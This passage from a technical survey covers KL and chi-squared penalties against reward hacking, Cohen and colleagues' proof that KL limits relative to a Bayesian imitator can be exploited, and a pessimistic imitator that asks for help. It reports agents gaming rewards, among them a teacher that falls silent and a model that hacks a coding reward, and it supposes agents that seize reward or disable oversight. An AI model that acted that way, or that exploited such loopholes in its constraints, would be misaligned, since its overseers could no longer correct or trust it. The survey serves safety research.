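First rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then splits into two parts:

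proxy = r · true reward + √(1 − r²) · remainder

Under the base policy, the remainder has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with the true reward. Let T be the new policy's gain in true reward and G its gain in proxy reward, both in these rescaled units. The average remainder under the new policy is

Σ μ₀ · (μ/μ₀ − 1) · remainder

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of products like this is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-square sizes. The remainder's is 1. The other factor's is √χ², where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, Σ μ²/μ₀ − 1. So G is at most r · T + √(1 − r²) · √χ², which rearranges to

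T ≥ (1/r) · (G − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

The agent should maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ², where χ² is its divergence from the base policy. If the lower bound on the improvement in true reward is positive, the agent's true reward is guaranteed to be higher than the base policy's.

For the cleaning robot, r is 0.978. If it always cleans the kitchen, √χ² is 1.41, and the bound guarantees a gain of 0.53 per step in the original units; the actual gain is 0.67. If it always visits the cellar, √χ² is 100, and the bound allows a loss of up to 2.35; the actual loss is 2.33. Chi-squared divergence separates the two policies more sharply than KL divergence because it grows with the ratio of visits, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio. The KL divergence is 9.2 nats for the cellar and 1.1 for the kitchen.

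A weaker proxy lowers the largest gain the bound can guarantee, even though the bound divides by r. That maximum is 0.63 · √χ² when r is 0.9 and 0.15 · √χ² when r is 0.3.

The guarantee gives no protection if the agent visits anything the base policy never visits, because the divergence is then infinite. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments in which a better policy exists but the right-hand side of the bound is never positive. Optimising the bound in these environments avoids reward hacking but does not improve the policy. The designer also has to know r, which depends on the true reward.

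The usual KL penalty compares the two policies' actions in each state, not the states they end up in. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no action-based penalty using KL or a broad family of other divergences can guarantee that a higher score on the penalised objective means a higher true reward. Small changes in action can add up over many steps. Suppose a robot passes a one-way door at every step, and its chance of going through rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The KL divergence is less than 0.004 nats per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance of ending up on the wrong side rises from 1% to 63%.

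The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, because the response is the only action. They differ for language models that work over many turns or use tools.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues could not calculate the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits directly, so they trained a second neural network to tell the visits apart and estimated the penalty from its output. They tested the method in five environments. The traffic task uses Pan and colleagues' proxy that rewards average speed, and the pandemic task uses their proxy that leaves out political cost. In the glucose task, the proxy is the cost of treatment and the true reward is the patient's health, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' insulin experiment. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In the grid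 world task, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards standing in a sprinkler from which all the plants appear watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five training runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits | Trained on true reward |
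|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose task, nearly all the further improvement came from applying the penalty to visits instead of actions, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. Chi-squared had a large advantage only in the tomato task, where it even beat training on the true reward. That training was supposed to give the upper limit, so it must have been imperfect. In the chatbot task, the difference between the two divergences was smaller than the variation between runs with KL.

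In the pandemic task, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on which states the agent visits, ignoring its actions. All the methods scored far below the achievable −2.65, probably because much better policies are too far from the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do. Penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, and this may matter more in practice than the best-case scores.

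### Optimising against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same assumption but ask for the best policy under the worst true reward that fits it. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the base policy's visits. The derivation is easiest to follow if we split the true reward instead of the proxy:

true reward = r · proxy + √(1 − r²) · remainder

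This remainder is uncorrelated with the proxy. Part of the change in visits serves to raise the proxy, and that part has no effect on the remainder's average. Only what is left, of size √(χ² − G²), can do harm. The worst case is therefore

T ≥ r · G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²)

For the robot that always cleans the kitchen, this guarantees a gain of 0.62 per step, compared with 0.53 from the earlier bound. No higher guarantee is possible from the same information, because for some reward function in the set, the gain equals the guaranteed amount.

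Each bound is positive exactly when G is greater than √(1 − r²) · √χ², so the robust version certifies no additional policies as improvements. It gives a higher floor for each policy, and training with it can lead to a different policy.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the same five kinds of task. As expected, it had better worst-case rewards than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, since it optimises worst-case reward. It also stayed competitive on the true reward. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 reward functions at random for each of several values of r. The robust policy's reward was higher on average and varied less over a wide range of these values, although they had trained it with only one value of r.

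The original method also had a practical fault. Its second network received too little training to recognise situations that the base policy never visits, so the agent still entered some of them. Training that network for longer reduced these visits and improved the worst-case reward without changing the objective.

Preparing for every correlated reward can make an agent too cautious, because many of those reward functions are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a variant that restricts the true reward to a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. The worst-case reward is then a list of weights, so a designer can see which features the policy neglects. When the true reward included features the designer had not listed, this variant lost much of its advantage, while the general version was hardly affected.

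Both versions still require choosing r. Liu and colleagues trained with several values and kept the one with the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. This doesn't require the true reward, but the chosen value may not match the real correlation, and the guarantee fails if the real correlation is lower.

All these methods also need a base policy worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that KL penalties produce good language models when the reference policy already performs well, and they correct the proxy itself for tasks where no such policy exists. Even a good base policy is often learned by imitating people. If the imitation is more likely than people are to take a harmful action, the quantilizer's bound is based on that higher probability and allows more harm.

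## When the known policy is a Bayesian imitation

Nobody can write down the probability of each action a trusted person might take, so developers train a model to predict what people do and use it as the base policy. Language models, for example, start out as predictors of human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a KL limit relative to an ideal Bayesian imitator may not keep an agent close to the people behind the data, no matter how safely those people behave.

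### Closeness to the imitator and closeness to the person

The imitator is trained to copy a trusted person, the demonstrator. Training reduces KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which is large if the imitator gives almost no probability to something the demonstrator does. The limit on the agent applies to KL(agent‖imitator). The designer wants KL(agent‖demonstrator) to be small, but it can be infinite even when the other two divergences are close to zero.

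Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. Suppose the demonstrator's coin always lands tails, the imitator gives heads a probability of 0.5%, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. KL(demonstrator‖imitator) is then 0.007 bits and KL(agent‖imitator) is 0, but KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite because the agent sometimes produces heads and the demonstrator never does.

An agent that produces heads once in 200 tosses may be of little concern unless heads earns a reward. The agent can then produce heads with certainty on any one toss, with a KL divergence from its original policy of log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. In situations the demonstrator has never faced, even a careful imitator cannot avoid giving some probability to actions the demonstrator would refuse to take, because the data do not show which actions those are.

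### A copy that switches plans

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, the Bayesian predictor on which AIXI is based. The predictor's model class contains every computable model of the demonstrator, and each extra bit of program length halves a model's prior weight. The imitator watches the demonstrator for a while and then predicts what the demonstrator would do next.

Let E be an event that has not happened before, such as the agent being about to take an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The proof then goes as follows:

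1. For every model of the demonstrator, the class contains a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then follows a plan with nearly the highest possible proxy reward.
2. The copy's program is longer by at most Δ bits, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the copy and the original predict the same actions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
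4. Every model has such a copy. When E first happens, the copies together therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the plan gives it.

KL(plan‖imitator) is therefore at most Δ bits over the agent's whole remaining life, whatever the agent observes. The theorem as stated in the 2024 text divides Δ by log 2, which, with natural logarithms, gives a looser bound than the proof supports. In nats, the proof gives Δ · ln 2, or about 0.69Δ.

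If the copy needs 30 extra bits, the plan incurs a penalty of at most 21 nats. The next table shows when the agent incurs it, assuming that the copies hold exactly 2^−30 of the weight and that all the other models give each planned action a probability of 1/2.

| Planned actions taken | Total cost without the copies (bits) | Total cost with the copies (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 29 |
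| 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 30 |

The imitator treats the agent's actions as the demonstrator's, so each planned action counts as evidence for the copies. After about 40 actions, the imitator assigns a probability of almost 1 to the demonstrator having switched to the plan, and following the plan adds almost no divergence from then on. Over a million actions, the divergence averages 0.00003 bits per action.

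The agent doesn't have to cause E itself. It can follow the imitator, using none of its budget, until something simple and new happens, and then use the budget. The pessimistic planner of Cohen and Hutter relies on a similar copy, which predicts zero reward after E and so makes the planner cautious. Here, giving weight to the same kind of strange hypothesis makes the imitator permissive.

### How large the bound is, and what it implies

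The extra program length has four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(h)) + d

K is the length of the shortest program for each item. U is the utility function, whose program is short if it just adds up rewards. The constant d covers the code for a search through plans, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The remaining term is for the number the copy needs to test whether its search has found a good enough plan. This number is the target value v multiplied by ξ(h), the probability the mixture gave to the history so far.

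Cohen and colleagues point out that v can be chosen to make this product a simple number, but the term may still not be negligible. If the history has a probability of about 2^−n, with n around 10 trillion, specifying n takes about 43 bits unless n happens to have a short description. A total of 100 bits is therefore more plausible than 30, though 100 bits is still only 69 nats for a lifetime.

The choice of universal computer also matters. It shifts prediction bounds only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter note, but a constant of 1,000 bits would raise this bound by 693 nats, and the theorem would then not cover tighter budgets.

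An agent that finds the best policy within its budget must do at least as well, by its own estimate, as the plan in the theorem. To conclude that this is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that only unsafe strategies, such as seizing control of the reward, earn nearly maximal reward. They take this assumption from the work on omitted features and reward tampering. If some harmless plan also earned nearly the maximum, the theorem would give no reason to expect disaster.

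### Why more training data hardly helps

More data brings the imitator closer to the demonstrator in familiar situations, but it affects the bound mainly by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in your second month of life with the simplest one in the past month. The recent event takes longer to describe, but not enormously longer.

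They prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "this is step T", because some large values of T have very short descriptions. After a trillion steps, for instance, step 2^64 is still to come.

That step is also 18 million times further on, and few agents would run long enough to reach it. A less dramatic bound is more useful for those that won't. Describing the current step number t takes roughly log₂ t bits, so a thousand times as much data adds about 10 bits to K(E) and about 10 more to the term for the history's probability. A designer with that much more data could then safely allow about 14 more nats (20 bits).

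Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that developers who want an imitator to restrain a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation.

### Limiting total variation is worse

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance does not necessarily solve the problem. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely than under the base policy are those that are optimal for the proxy, even if the base policy is the demonstrator itself.

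If the limit lets the agent move 1% of its probability, the agent takes that 1% from the plans with the lowest proxy reward and puts it on the plan with the highest. If that plan is to disable human oversight, the agent does so with 1% probability, although the demonstrator never would. A KL limit relative to the demonstrator would rule this out, because the divergence would be infinite. KL divergence is therefore the better measure for this purpose, as long as the base policy gives zero probability to the behavior the designer wants to prevent.

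### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in practice by training an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, generated the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment model scored how positive it was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

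The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent had found a rewarding strategy, the penalty no longer constrained it, and a penalty large enough to do so also stopped the agent from learning at all. They instead built a policy that cannot exceed a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

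The teachers drifted towards saying nothing. An empty message from the teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the sentiment model scores as neutral, at 0.5. Because each reply earns a reward, short exchanges earn more in total. With made-up numbers, five friendly exchanges of 50 tokens at 0.9 each earn 4.5, while 32 silent exchanges of 8 tokens earn 16.

As in the proof, most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the start. Once the transcript contained a few empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them. A limit of 20 nats also let the agent switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. Under a limit of 10 nats, it could not make this switch and was silent only some of the time.

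GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less optimised teacher, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% ± 3.6 | 96.0% ± 2.2 |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% ± 4.1 | 71.0% ± 5.1 |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% ± 4.3 | 85.7% ± 4.0 |

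The researchers also retrained agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budgets, which halved the average KL per token. Empty messages stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A low KL per token therefore gives little assurance in a long conversation, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL.

**What the experiment leaves untested.** The theorem relies on plans with nearly maximal reward being simple because a short program can search for them. The experiment does not test this step because, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, silence is simple for an unrelated reason. The experiment also includes no unprecedented event that triggers a switch.

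No one measured the agent's distance from real teachers either. Cohen and colleagues argue that it must exceed 10 nats, since e^10 is about 22,000 and they doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a reasonable guess about real teachers, but it is less certain for Mixtral's training text, which may well include broken transcripts with empty turns.

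The models are also old and small by current standards. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues still describe the systems of the time as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

### Evidence from later training runs

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports a starker failure of the same safeguard. The researchers trained a model on human demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for diverging from the demonstration-trained model. On a coding task called countdown, the model hacked the reward more than 96% of the time at every penalty strength they tried. Their method, VARL, cut the rate to 1%.

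The paper attributes this to KL working on single tokens, while the qualities people care about belong to whole texts. This explanation is incomplete, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence of the whole text. A simpler explanation is that the penalties were weak, with coefficients of 0 (no penalty), 0.001 and 0.01. The result is better evidence about common practice than about Cohen and colleagues' theorem, which also covers tight KL budgets.

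Other work supports the idea that reinforcement learning exploits the base model's uncertainty. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning on 60 competition mathematics problems. The base model's confidence almost perfectly identified the tenth of positions where the two versions differed most, with up to a 98% chance of ranking a random one of them above a random other position. A position's distance into the answer was almost no help in identifying them, whereas in the teacher experiment the agent used its budget early. The link with uncertainty does not show that the changes are harmful, because an uncertain base model leaves room for good changes as well as bad ones.

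There is also reason to doubt that current training would find the plan in the theorem, because an agent that learns from sampled attempts would need about a billion of them to see a plan with probability 2^−30 even once. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this limit with small models trained on text games. Because the researchers wrote the games, they can calculate how an ideal Bayesian would hedge between an old rule and a new one, and how often a model should take the winning action by chance before any reinforcement.

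Rarity protects against plans that pay off only when complete, but it did not protect against silence. This is probably because even a few empty messages leave room for more replies in an episode, so the agent could move towards silence step by step. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the world would not need to find the plan by chance.

### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy Cohen and colleagues propose comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). The imitator in that paper keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator, chosen by the same rule as in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, so a smaller α keeps more models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

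Suppose three models of a person who cleans a house remain plausible, and α is 0.01.

| Model | Posterior weight | Clean kitchen | Clean bedroom | Mix two products | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 0 | – |
| B | 0.08 | 60% | 40% | 0 | – |
| C | 0.02 | 50% | 30% | 20% | – |
| Bayesian imitator | – | 68.8% | 30.8% | 0.4% | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | – | 50% | 30% | 0 | 20% |

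An agent can mix the products with certainty if its KL limit relative to the Bayesian imitator is at least 8 bits. If the limit is instead set relative to the pessimistic imitator, no finite value is large enough.

The general proof takes one line. If the true model of the demonstrator is among those kept, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Lower probabilities in the base policy can only increase the divergence, so

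KL(agent‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)

Any agent within b nats of the imitator is therefore within b nats of the demonstrator. The copies that made the Bayesian imitator fail are not a problem here, because adding a model to the set cannot raise the minimum. As with the guardrail, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

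The agent must be free not to act. In the cleaning example, an agent that always chooses for itself uses at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, of its budget per choice, so a budget of 10 nats allows at most 44 such choices. Cohen and colleagues suggest giving unfinished histories a utility of 0, so that the agent acts whenever its budget allows, and having it ask a person otherwise.

### How often it asks

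Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an infinite life is at most

(number of actions) · α^−3 · (24/w + 12)

A finite sum lets the imitator keep asking forever, but less and less often. For example, if θ fell as 1/√t, the sum would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

The bound is too large to be useful in practice. With 10 actions, a prior weight w of 0.01 and a failure probability of 0.001, α is 10^−5 and the bound is about 2 × 10^19. The imitator could have a 10% chance of asking at each of more than 10^22 steps. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows as the fourth power of 1/w, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call a weakness. As with the pessimistic planner, letting the demonstrator act alone at first can raise w, and w rises quickly if many of the wrong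 models make different predictions early on.

The results in their toy example were far better than the bound. The demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the place needs a Michelin star. A client quits on noticing that the recommendations no longer fit. The imitator started with about half a million models and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit. The model class was built to contain the true demonstrator, and the models were simple enough to compute exactly.

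### Obstacles to using the remedy

The negative and positive results depend on idealisation to different degrees. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and a trained network may give no weight to a hypothesis such as "the person switches to a reward-maximising plan after this event". Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it fails here, better predictors could fail in the same way. This is a good reason for concern about future systems, but it is not a prediction about any particular one.

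The remedy needs a working approximation, and nobody has one for large models. A developer could train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. But if they all assign a 0.4% probability to mixing the products, the minimum is also 0.4%, and the agent can amplify it as before. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant hypotheses. The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be in the model class, and no program matches a real person exactly. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's prior weight, for which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general guidance.

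Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar guarantee without a KL limit. If the mentors are short programs and the imagined loss L is large enough, the agent never takes an action that every mentor assigns zero probability. However, human mentors are far from being short programs, and this agent is also uncomputable.

In the LessWrong forum discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you could not do yourself. Another replies that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. The first answers that reward generalises further, because a person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to produce the steps that lead to it.

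The agent can outperform the demonstrator somewhat by consistently choosing what the demonstrator would choose only sometimes. Suppose a chess player finds the best move 30% of the time. An agent that always plays it diverges from the player by 1.2 nats per move, or 48 nats over a game of 40 moves. With a Bayesian imitator, a limit of 48 nats would already permit a 30-bit plan of the kind in the theorem. With the pessimistic imitator, the designer can allow this much divergence because moves that the player would never make stay impossible. The designer still has to worry about harmful actions that the player would take once in a million times, and the agent still can't play a brilliant move that no human would consider.
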